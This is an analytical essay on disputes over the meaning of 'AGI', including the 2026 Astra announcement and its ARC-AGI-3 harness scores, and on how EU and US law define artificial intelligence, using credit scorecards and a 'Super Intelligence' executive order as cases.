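Chalmers thought the test could fail for a few very basic concepts, because people may have no other words for stating a real disagreement. "AGI" is not one of these, since everyone who has defined it used other words. But people can also disagree about how to apply those other words. Two people who agree to talk about learning instead may disagree about whether a language model learns during a conversation, and they would have to repeat the test with "learn".

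### Astra without the word "AGI"

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Stated without the term "AGI", its position is that nobody has shown that Astra can do this. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web).

Brockman's claim is harder to restate because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither he nor Huang specified a definition or a test. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman thought that the ability to use a computer could mark the start of the AGI era, so he may have meant that Astra can operate ordinary software well enough to do a good deal of office work alone. On this reading, ARC Prize could accept his claim, and he could accept that nobody has shown Astra can learn every human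 skill. They would disagree only about which achievement should be called AGI.

But if Brockman had OpenAI's charter in mind, he was claiming that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is a claim about the world. The public evidence for it is thin. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results, including 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's benchmarks for economic work was missing from the launch. None of this refutes the claim, because a benchmark percentage doesn't show how people who do the job would score.

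Huang's post contains almost nothing except the disputed word. Earlier in the year he had said that AGI already existed, but R&D World reports that he defined it as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app succeeds only briefly. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero. If he meant the same thing in September, his claim was much smaller than most readers would have understood.

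Marcus's objection still applies when the word is banned, because his complaint was that Huang had given nobody anything to check. He did not deny that Astra was an advance. In the physics forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him calling it "pretty impressive".

Marcus has a test of his own. In a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, he listed ten tasks and agreed that an AI system would have to complete at least eight. Three of them are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Completing eight tasks requires doing at least one of these three, so hardly any human would pass.

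Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since Marcus also helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The bet dates from the end of 2024, before that definition, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that the bet is a poor test of whether a machine matches an ordinary person.

### Which score is Astra's?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

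Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model retains. The standard harness, which gave the lower score, is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with this harness even when its reasoning setting was "none".

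Part of the public argument about these numbers came from a mistaken comparison. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's score should have been given as 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's.

Correcting the mistake doesn't settle which number is really Astra's score. But if we ban the phrase "Astra's score", OpenAI and ARC Prize agree about what happened with each harness and disagree about what a benchmark should measure. OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) for letting a model retain its reasoning. The Decoder summarises OpenAI's view as being that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up around a model as well as the model itself. ARC Prize wants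 a common set-up so that it can compare companies fairly, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Both approaches have some merit. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so someone comparing Astra with people could reasonably let Astra do the same. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model should use the same software for both. Software matters for other companies' models too. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2 per cent to solving every level.

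The table sorts the main claims in the dispute.

| Claim or question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other | Already agreed |
| With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels | Already agreed |
| Can Astra learn as efficiently where there are no fixed rules or clear goals? | More tests |
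| Does it do most paid work better than people? | Comparisons with workers in many occupations |
| Is the context management part of the system? | A decision about what to measure |
| Does AGI require the ability to learn any human skill, or only to do most paid work? | A decision about the word |

ARC Prize is cautious because of the two open questions about what Astra can do. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have a narrow format and behave predictably. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. So the September dispute was partly about what "AGI" means, and the people involved could have made faster progress on the rest by saying which ability they meant.

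### Essentially contested concepts

People in a verbal dispute could seemingly end it by giving the word two meanings, but some may refuse because they care about who gets to use the word. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that such people need not be confused. He called the concepts they argue over *essentially contested concepts*, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. He imagined a sport in which every team has its own style and the title of champion belongs to whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters think theirs are the true champions and keep trying to persuade the others. A separate title for each style would not satisfy any of them.

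Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind. "Intelligence" meets some of them better than others.

| Gallie's condition | Does "intelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| To apply the concept is to credit something with a valued achievement | Yes, "intelligent" is usually praise |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including learning, reasoning and language |
| People can describe it differently by ranking the parts differently | Yes, Chollet puts learning first and OpenAI's charter puts work first |
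| It can change in ways nobody can predict | Yes, few people would now list chess as a criterion |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own against theirs | Mostly, among researchers |
| All sides trace the concept to an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful, since many start from humans but Legg and Hutter do not treat humans as the standard |
| Continued competition helps to sustain or develop the original achievement | Doubtful, though rivalry has led to better tests |

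The doubtful conditions matter because Gallie added them to distinguish essentially contested concepts from words that people merely use for different things. Supporters of rival teams have a reason to fight over one title if they all admire the same early players and claim to be their heirs. Legg and Hutter propose a scale for all possible agents, while Chollet uses comparisons with people. They don't seem to be competing to carry on the same tradition, so separate names might be enough.

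In the June 2026 paper on definitional alignment, Aguilera Briones applies Gallie to AGI more cautiously, leaving open whether the concept has a shared original example and using only the prediction that more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the disagreement. That prediction is right about uneven systems, which meet one definition of AGI and fail another. It is less clearly right about future systems, because a machine that met the charter's formula, learned any human skill as fast as people do and passed Marcus's ten tasks would leave much less to argue about, even if nobody had agreed on a definition.

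### Arguing about how to use a word

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain how people can have a real disagreement even when they mean different things by a word. They discuss an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Someone who says Secretariat was an athlete and someone who says he wasn't may agree about how fast he ran and what species he belonged to, and each may be using "athlete" correctly in their own sense. They disagree about how people should use the word, a kind of dispute that Plunkett and Sundell call *metalinguistic negotiation*.

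Such negotiations can be serious. Suppose one official's definition of "torture" excludes a certain interrogation method and another's includes it. They could agree to say "narrow torture" and "broad torture", but laws prohibit *torture* and people consider *torture* wrong, so the definition that prevails may affect what interrogators do to prisoners. Chalmers also allowed that a dispute about a word can matter a great deal if people attach consequences to the word.

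Marcus's phrase "corporate fiat" makes sense as a move in this kind of negotiation. He objected to a chief executive deciding by announcement what researchers should count as AGI. ARC Prize, too, reserves the name for a system that can learn any human skill, which Astra has not been shown to do.

One objection is that the participants believe they are arguing about machines. Marcus called it "a scientific question". Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can negotiate over a word without realising it, just as they can follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state. This is plausible for the dispute about Secretariat, because no further fact about the horse would help settle it. It only partly explains the dispute about Astra, because tests could still show whether Astra learns efficiently outside games. Someone who treats that whole dispute as a negotiation over a word may stop looking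 for this evidence.

The negotiation needs a different kind of reason. "AGI should mean the ability to do most paid work, because governments need to know when to prepare for unemployment" is a good reason if the word is meant to warn governments, but not for a psychologist who wants to compare how minds learn. People who first say what they want the word for may find that they don't need to share it.

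### A procedure for judging claims about AGI

Aguilera Briones doesn't propose another definition, but a way of checking whether a definition is fit for deciding publicly if a system is AGI. An evaluator rates the definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Testability*: could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- *Generality*: does it require breadth, or can the person making the claim choose favourable tasks?
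- *Autonomy*: does it state whether a system must act on its own?
- *Comparison*: does it specify which people, or what other standard, a system has to match?
- *Stability*: will a result still mean the same thing after someone revises the test?

The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The evaluator gives no total score, so a precise definition cannot make up for a company judging its own product.

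The charter's formula gets "partial" on all five criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's do best, with "high" for testability, generality and comparison. Aguilera Briones then examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if AGI requires only performance on a broad enough selection of tasks. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which also uses a well-educated adult but requires a system to match the adult's whole range of abilities. The claim sounds strong because it uses the same demanding comparison, but only on a convenient list of tasks.

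This diagnosis is useful and applies to September. Huang's post would not meet the first criterion, because it gives no condition that a system could fail. The record of interests would show that OpenAI built Astra and that Nvidia sells the chips for such systems. Aguilera Briones rightly warns that an interest in a verdict does not make the verdict false.

The September results also show a weakness in the ratings. Chollet's definition gets "high" for testability because the ARC benchmarks have fixed tasks and conditions for success. When Aguilera Briones applied the procedure, the best entry in the 2025 competition had solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version. Astra has since nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context management, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI. The benchmark is easy to score, but passing it isn't sufficient for AGI as ARC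 Prize defines it. The definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and no fixed set of games can test that, so "partial" would have been a fairer rating.

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and selected the claim, but concedes that nobody has checked whether independent evaluators would give the same ratings. For now, the procedure works best as a list of questions to ask anyone who announces AGI.

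### The AGI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but the agreement excluded AGI. Public accounts suggest that, under the terms from 2019, OpenAI itself would decide when it had achieved AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom joked to TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI was the level of intelligence at which OpenAI chose to end its obligations to Microsoft.

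Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss press reports of leaked documents that allowed OpenAI to declare AGI only after ChatGPT had generated $100 billion in profits. This condition fails as an account of intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a popular product that never learned anything, while a brilliant machine given away for free would earn nothing. As a contractual condition, it has the advantage that accountants can count profits, though Fletcher and Khan point out that it is still unclear what it means for an AI system to "generate" them.

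They also argue that such a threshold changes what companies want to say about the same technology. Companies may benefit from delaying an announcement or keeping their systems' abilities vague. Others may benefit if AGI is declared early. Elon Musk claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two later models had already achieved a form of AGI, which would have excluded those models from Microsoft's licence.

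The companies changed the arrangement twice within a year.

| Terms | Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI, according to public accounts | Microsoft's rights, which did not extend to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to offering it to developers through its Azure cloud service |
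| April 2026 | The public terms do not show whether the panel still has a role | Much less, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and payments do not depend on technical milestones |

The panel made the decision less one-sided, but the announcement did not give it a public definition of AGI to apply. Microsoft might have kept its exclusive rights for years longer if the experts had used ARC Prize's definition rather than a looser one. Aguilera Briones notes that the companies have not explained why they changed the terms in April 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had found the AGI condition unworkable.

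Brockman therefore spoke in September 2026, five months after the AGI label had lost most of its commercial importance. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler reproduces a report of Brockman's reply when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and given Microsoft good reason to ask what he meant, but he could now say "we're there" and leave the meaning to his listeners.

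### Should researchers drop the term?

If "AGI" has no agreed meaning and invites this sort of announcement, perhaps researchers should stop using the term. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued for something close to this in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who share the word assume they share a goal. Another is what they call generality debt, in which researchers promise a "general" system and so postpone deciding what it should be able to do, for whom and how well.

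They want researchers to set more specific goals, pursue several worthwhile goals at once and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This amounts to applying Chalmers' test in advance. A laboratory that cannot use the term "AGI" has to describe what it is building, such as an agent that can do a small firm's accounts for a year with no more errors than a bookkeeper. Other people can then ask whether the agent is worth building and, later, whether it works.

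A replacement term does not help unless it comes with a better definition. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI" to "AGI". In his test, as Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. This is more precise than most definitions of AGI, but like OpenAI's formula it depends on which jobs an economy pays for.

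The best reason for keeping the term is that a vague word can be useful. Residents can prepare for a "big storm" before anyone has agreed on what wind speed counts as big. Similarly, researchers who disagree about definitions can meet at a conference on AGI, read each other's papers, and warn governments about machines that might do most of what people do. Aguilera Briones accepts that a word used to coordinate people can be vaguer than one used to give verdicts, and that a trigger for precautions can reasonably allow some false alarms.

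This is a good defence of the word as the name of a research field or a broad concern. But people stop heeding a warning they hear too often, and companies have commercial reasons to announce that AGI has arrived. The word also suggests a single moment when everything changes, whereas Fortune reports that even Brockman now thinks AGI has come in bits and pieces. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal is strongest where people use the word to set a goal or claim a result, since they can nearly always name the ability they mean.

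Removing the word "AGI" from promises that already contain it would be harder. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that comes close to building AGI. To restate that promise without the word, OpenAI would have to say which abilities the rival's system must have for the promise to apply.

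## How laws decide what counts as artificial intelligence

OpenAI can leave "AGI" vague in its charter because courts won't fine anyone for misreading it. Lawmakers who impose duties on sellers of artificial intelligence need a boundary that people can apply, even if the ordinary concept of intelligence has none. Companies need to know before they launch a product whether the duties apply, and officials in different cities have to treat similar products alike. Some cases will remain undecided however carefully lawmakers draft the definition.

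### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People have no rule for deciding whether it is a cat, because they have never needed one. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*, meaning that however carefully people define a word for things in the world, an unforeseen case may turn up that the definition does not settle.

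Open texture is different from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over piles they see every day. "Gold" has open texture because chemists apply the word without hesitation now, but might hesitate if they found a metal that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought geometry was free of this problem, so in his view no future discovery will make us wonder what a triangle is.

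The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart explained that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. Those who banned cars wanted peace and quiet, but they never considered how much of it they would give up for a child's enjoyment, so a judge has to decide that when a case about a toy car comes up. Lon Fuller objected in 1958 that even a clear case can become unclear if one considers the purpose of the rule. His example was a working army truck that veterans want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

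A legal definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers things the law has no good reason to regulate, and *under-inclusive* if it omits things the law has good reason to regulate. If the park rule is meant to protect people on foot, "vehicle" is over-inclusive because it covers ambulances and under-inclusive because it omits galloping horses. Omitting horses would not be a mistake in a dictionary definition of "vehicle", because a horse is not a vehicle in ordinary English. Critics judge a legal definition by how well it serves its purpose, as Carnap judged explications.

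### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In its first draft, from 2021, the European Commission defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, for goals set by people, using at least one technique on an attached list. The list had three groups:

- machine learning
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, including expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts
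- statistical methods, search and optimisation

This definition was fairly easy to apply, because developers usually know which techniques they have used. Poretschkin (2026) recounts its history in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* Critics complained that the list covered a lot of conventional software, which also uses statistics and optimisation. Others feared that it would miss techniques nobody had invented yet, and doubted that officials could update it fast enough. In a compromise draft, the member states' governments replaced the list with explanatory paragraphs about the first two groups of techniques. The final Act defines an AI system without listing techniques, in words close to a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

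The definition in Article 3(1) has seven elements. The table follows the interpretation in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| Element | Required? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Hardware and software, including quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute |
| Designed to work with some autonomy | Yes | Anything except systems that people operate entirely by hand |
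| Adaptiveness after deployment | No, a system "may" have it | Systems that go on learning while in use |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Yes | Goals that developers state, and goals that one can only work out from a system's behaviour |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Yes | Systems that do more than follow rules written entirely by people |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Anything from a spam warning to a film |
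| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Yes | Effects on objects or on digital spaces |

Six of the elements are necessary and together they are sufficient, so Article 3(1) has the form of an exact definition. The optional element, adaptiveness after deployment, does not affect which systems qualify, but the word "may" makes clear that it is not required. Wang and Chollet connect intelligence with learning, and without that word, a company could claim that its language model stopped being AI when training ended.

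Most of the required elements exclude very little. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees is a machine, works without anyone's help, has an objective, and makes decisions that affect the room. It lacks only inference, because an engineer wrote its one rule. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Poretschkin cites, likewise considers inference the only element that separates AI from conventional software. Whether almost any doubtful system counts as AI therefore depends on what "infers" means.

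### What the guidelines add

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

The European Commission distinguishes two phases in a system's life, when developers build it and when people use it. An element of the AI definition may be present in one phase and absent in the other. This matters most for inference, which the Commission associates mainly with the building phase. Suppose a bank trains a program on past loans, and the program produces a page of rules for approving new ones. Software that then only follows those rules works just like software that follows rules written by the bank's staff, but it can count as AI because its rules came from data.

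Developers can find which methods of building AI systems count as inference in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which lists machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge. Two of the three groups from 2021 therefore remain as an aid to interpretation.

The Commission also gives examples of systems that fall outside the definition, or may do so:

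- *Aids to mathematical optimisation*, such as machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth
- *Basic data processing*, such as a spreadsheet, a chart of sales, or a database search for last month's customers
- *Classical heuristics*, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules
- *Simple prediction*, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

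It is hard to find one principle behind these examples. The Commission excludes the chess program because it applies preset rules and doesn't learn from data. But it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although doctors supplied their knowledge. It excludes the satellite system, which does learn from data, because that system only does an established job more efficiently. The Commission adds that long-standing use may indicate that a method is only basic data processing, so a technique could stop counting as AI after enough years of use.

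The Commission writes that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that no exhaustive list of systems inside or outside it is possible. This is a reasonable response to open texture, but it leaves developers with examples of non-AI systems that differ from AI in several ways at once, as a pocket calculator differs from a person.

One passage is worse than incomplete. In discussing linear and logistic regression, two long-established statistical methods, the Commission seems to say that such models can infer but do no more than basic data processing. Poretschkin points out that this conflicts with recital 12. The conflict has the same form as Socrates' refutations:

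1. Anything that can infer does more than basic data processing.
2. Regression models can infer.
3. Regression models do no more than basic data processing.

These statements cannot all be true. A court would probably keep the first, which comes from the Act itself. Regression models would not be AI systems if the court rejected the second statement, but they could be if it rejected the third.

### Two credit scorecards

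Banks care whether logistic regression counts as AI because many of them use it to decide who gets a loan. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry extensive obligations, but the list applies only to AI systems. When the Commission consulted the public on the definition, industry representatives repeatedly doubted that logistic regression should count.

Poretschkin sorts systems by how much the data determine about the way they turn inputs into outputs.

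| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rules written entirely by people |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Ordinary logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression that selects its own variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rules or of the comparisons between cases | A decision tree, which splits cases by a series of questions |
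| 4 | The features in terms of which the system represents its input | Deep neural networks, including language models |

The definition excludes level 0 and includes levels 3 and 4, but levels 1 and 2 are unclear. One can argue that a regression model is not derived from data, because people chose its formula in advance, or that it is, because the formula cannot give an answer until its coefficients have been estimated from data.

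Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven then built two scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts such as income and late payments, and a higher total means a lower risk of default. For the first scorecard, a decision-tree program divided the values of each fact into intervals, and another automatic procedure chose which facts to use. For the second, people did both by hand. Logistic regression set the points on both scorecards.

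| | Semi-automatic scorecard | Manual scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Points for no, one, or at least two payments 30 to 59 days late | 8, −13, −28 | 8, −14, −29 |
| Number of income intervals | 8 | 5 |
| Chance of ranking a random reliable borrower above a random defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Level | 3 | 1 |

Although the scorecards rank borrowers about equally well and some of their rules are almost the same, the first is an AI system under the Act and the second may not be. A bank that examined only the final step would get the wrong answer, because both scorecards end in logistic regression. The decision tree is not an AI system by itself either, because dividing incomes into intervals is not a prediction or a decision. Poretschkin therefore examines the whole process and assigns it the highest level reached by any of its parts.

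Even then, the boundaries between levels are not sharp. The scorecard stays at level 3 if an expert merges two of the program's income intervals, but if she replaces all the intervals with her own, they no longer come from the data. Poretschkin does not say how many she would have to change before the level changes. The difference between selecting a structure and constructing one is also a matter of degree. Suppose a program divides a scale from 0 to 100 and may cut it only at whole numbers. With one cut it has 99 options, and with two it has 4,851, so it is selecting from a list that someone could have written out. With fifty cuts it has about 5 × 10²⁸ options, and Poretschkin treats the result as constructed by the program.

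If the aim is to protect people from unfair or mistaken refusals, a definition that omits the manual scorecard is too narrow, because an applicant refused under it loses just as much. A lender might also escape the Act by redrawing the intervals by hand, with little loss of accuracy. Anyone can read the program's intervals on the printed scorecard, which weakens the argument that the manual scorecard is different because staff can explain intervals they chose themselves. The best reason for treating the two differently is that rules derived from data can reproduce patterns nobody intended, but this also applies to some extent to the points on both scorecards.

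### Can practitioners apply the definition?

Engineers may classify ordinary products without trouble even if legal scholars disagree about regression. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how 78 employees of a large industrial company applied the Act using a website that assigned each system a risk category based on their answers to a series of questions. Eleven employees each used a first version to classify a system from their own work while the researchers watched. The other 67 used the final version alone, and the website recorded which help buttons they clicked.

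The observed users often found it hard to decide whether their system met the definition of an AI system, even though their examples included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and a program that looks for fights in video from trains, which are not borderline cases like the scorecards. Some of the confusion may have come from the website's paraphrase, which condensed the seven elements into three. One of the three was that the system "makes decisions with some autonomy", but the Act also covers systems that only make predictions or produce content. The researchers also collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines.

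Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them mentioned the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside inspection, so the definition of AI was not the most prominent obstacle in that group. In the first group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the website without help.

Schnitzer and colleagues found that people felt uncertain about how to classify their systems. They saw several people misclassify them, but did not report an error rate or show how often uncertainty led to a wrong answer. They mention an earlier study by Hanif and colleagues that focused on accuracy, though it used a draft of the Act.

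The users looked at definitions and worked examples more than any other help, and links to the text of the Act helped them least. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems with the reasons for each decision. A catalogue like this is compatible with the Commission's statement that no exhaustive list is possible. It would help most with new systems that closely resemble those already classified, and the reasons would show which resemblances mattered.

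### Two definitions in US law

Congress has defined artificial intelligence more than once. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 gives five alternatives. In shortened form, they are:

1. a system that works in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience
2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action
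3. a system designed to think or act like a human
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
5. a system designed to act rationally

Each alternative is sufficient and none is necessary. The section also introduces them with "includes", so something might be artificial intelligence without fitting any of them. The definition resembles a cluster account with a threshold of one, which makes it very broad. For example, the fourth alternative could cover the methods inside a pocket calculator, because long division is a cognitive task.

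The second definition, in title 15 of the United States Code, section 9401(3), is a single formula. According to CounselStack, Congress enacted it on 1 January 2021 as part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases its main sentence: artificial intelligence is a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. According to a further sentence, such systems perceive their environments, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

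Unlike the EU, Congress did not list content among the outputs. A program that paints pictures still fits the US definition if each brushstroke counts as a prediction or decision, and the European Commission notes that one can describe generated content this way. The EU lists content separately because so many systems now produce it.

The table applies all four definitions to different ways of making a credit scorecard and to a language model. Several entries are arguable because no court has decided these cases.

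| System | EU draft of 2021 | Final EU Act | Section 238(g) | Section 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write all the rules and points | Arguable | No | Arguable | Probably not |
| Staff set the intervals, regression sets the points | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| A program sets the intervals and regression sets the points | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

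The definitions give the same result for the language model and differ most on the simplest systems. Legislators concerned only with powerful AI could use any of them, but would also need a way to exclude less powerful systems.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which gave a new name to the systems that section 9401(3) covers. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* contains the full text. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They do not have to change statutes or older regulations, contracts and grants.

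Trump had proposed the name a week earlier at the United Nations, complaining that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". On the day of the order, he said the technology is "not artificial" but "very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times reports that the change was also meant to improve public opinion of AI, at a time when 71 per cent of people in one poll wanted stricter controls. Plunkett and Sundell would recognise this as an attempt to change how people use a word because of the attitudes attached to it.

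The order changes the term without changing what it covers. Under section 3(a), "Super Intelligence" means whatever section 9401(3) covers, unless another law provides otherwise. A program that predicts when an army truck will need new tyres was classed as artificial intelligence on 28 September and as Super Intelligence two days later. The stipulation is clear, but Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a technical term. Researchers generally use it for intelligence far beyond the best human minds, and people who propose banning the development of superintelligence mean the same thing.

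The order's stated reasons do not fit its definition. Section 1 justifies the name by saying that "today's frontier systems" do much more than automate separate parts of human intelligence, but the program for truck tyres automates only one small part. On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the accord calls for controls and audits from companies that train and deploy frontier models, a much smaller group than the makers of everything in section 9401(3).

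Section 3(b) could lead to a change in what the term covers. It gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the abilities described in section 1. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify or replace that of artificial intelligence, and list the changes that other statutes would need. No draft seems to have become public around the deadline of 28 November. Kratsios may still have met it, because, as Arnold & Porter point out, the order does not specify whether anyone outside the government will see the proposal.

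Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it replaced section 9401(3) with a definition limited to frontier systems, every law that relies on the current wording would stop covering simpler programs. Mondaq expects the proposal to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the legal basis for the government's work on AI standards. A narrow definition might suit a law about the most powerful models but exclude too much in a law about research funding.

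For now, the order has modest effects because it places no duties on private companies and contains no penalties. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* advises companies that a federal document that doesn't mention "artificial intelligence" may be using the new term. Searching government websites for the old term will miss such documents.

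Trump has tried to extend the term "super intelligence" beyond the government. In October he wrote that the White House considered people who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon require the new term. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as a violation of free speech.

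### Laws without the term "AI"

The order shows that a government can rename AI without changing what the law covers. In 2023 the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed that laws stop using the term "AI" to define their scope. Poretschkin reports that Schuett argued most existing definitions do not meet the requirements for a legal definition, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be possible for people to understand and apply. Schuett thought lawmakers should start from the risks they want to reduce and name the main sources of those risks. A source might be a technique such as reinforcement learning, a use such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world.

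A law on lending could then cover any automated system that scores applicants for credit. It would apply to both scorecards, and no bank would have to decide whether logistic regression infers. The law would also be harder to avoid, since a lender that redraws a few intervals is still scoring applicants. This is a strong argument for the approach when a rule is meant to protect people from a particular kind of decision.

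Schuett's proposal also has drawbacks. The terms "facial recognition" and "credit" have open texture too, though lawyers have more experience with "credit". A law that lists uses will miss harmful uses that nobody has thought of, much as critics feared the Commission's list would miss new techniques. Lawmakers can add to the list, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

One can also defend a general definition on the grounds that meeting the EU's version, Article 3(1), rarely has consequences by itself. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Obligations depend mostly on further lists of prohibited practices, high-risk uses and systems that must be transparent. A maker of video games can therefore usually ignore a dispute about whether its software infers. The Act already does much of what Schuett recommends, but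 it adds a general definition as a further condition.

The additional condition is useful if the duties make sense only for AI. A requirement about the quality of training data, for example, has nothing to apply to when staff wrote all of a system's rules. But if the duty is to give reasons for refusing a loan, the condition only exempts some systems, and applicants need reasons whichever kind of system refused them. Lawmakers could decide separately for each duty whether to include the condition, instead of using one definition for all of them.

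A broad definition also does little harm in laws that impose no duties. It matters little if officials who fund research or count the government's AI systems include a few doubtful cases, and they benefit from using the same term as other agencies. The definition in Section 9401(3) is adequate for these uses.

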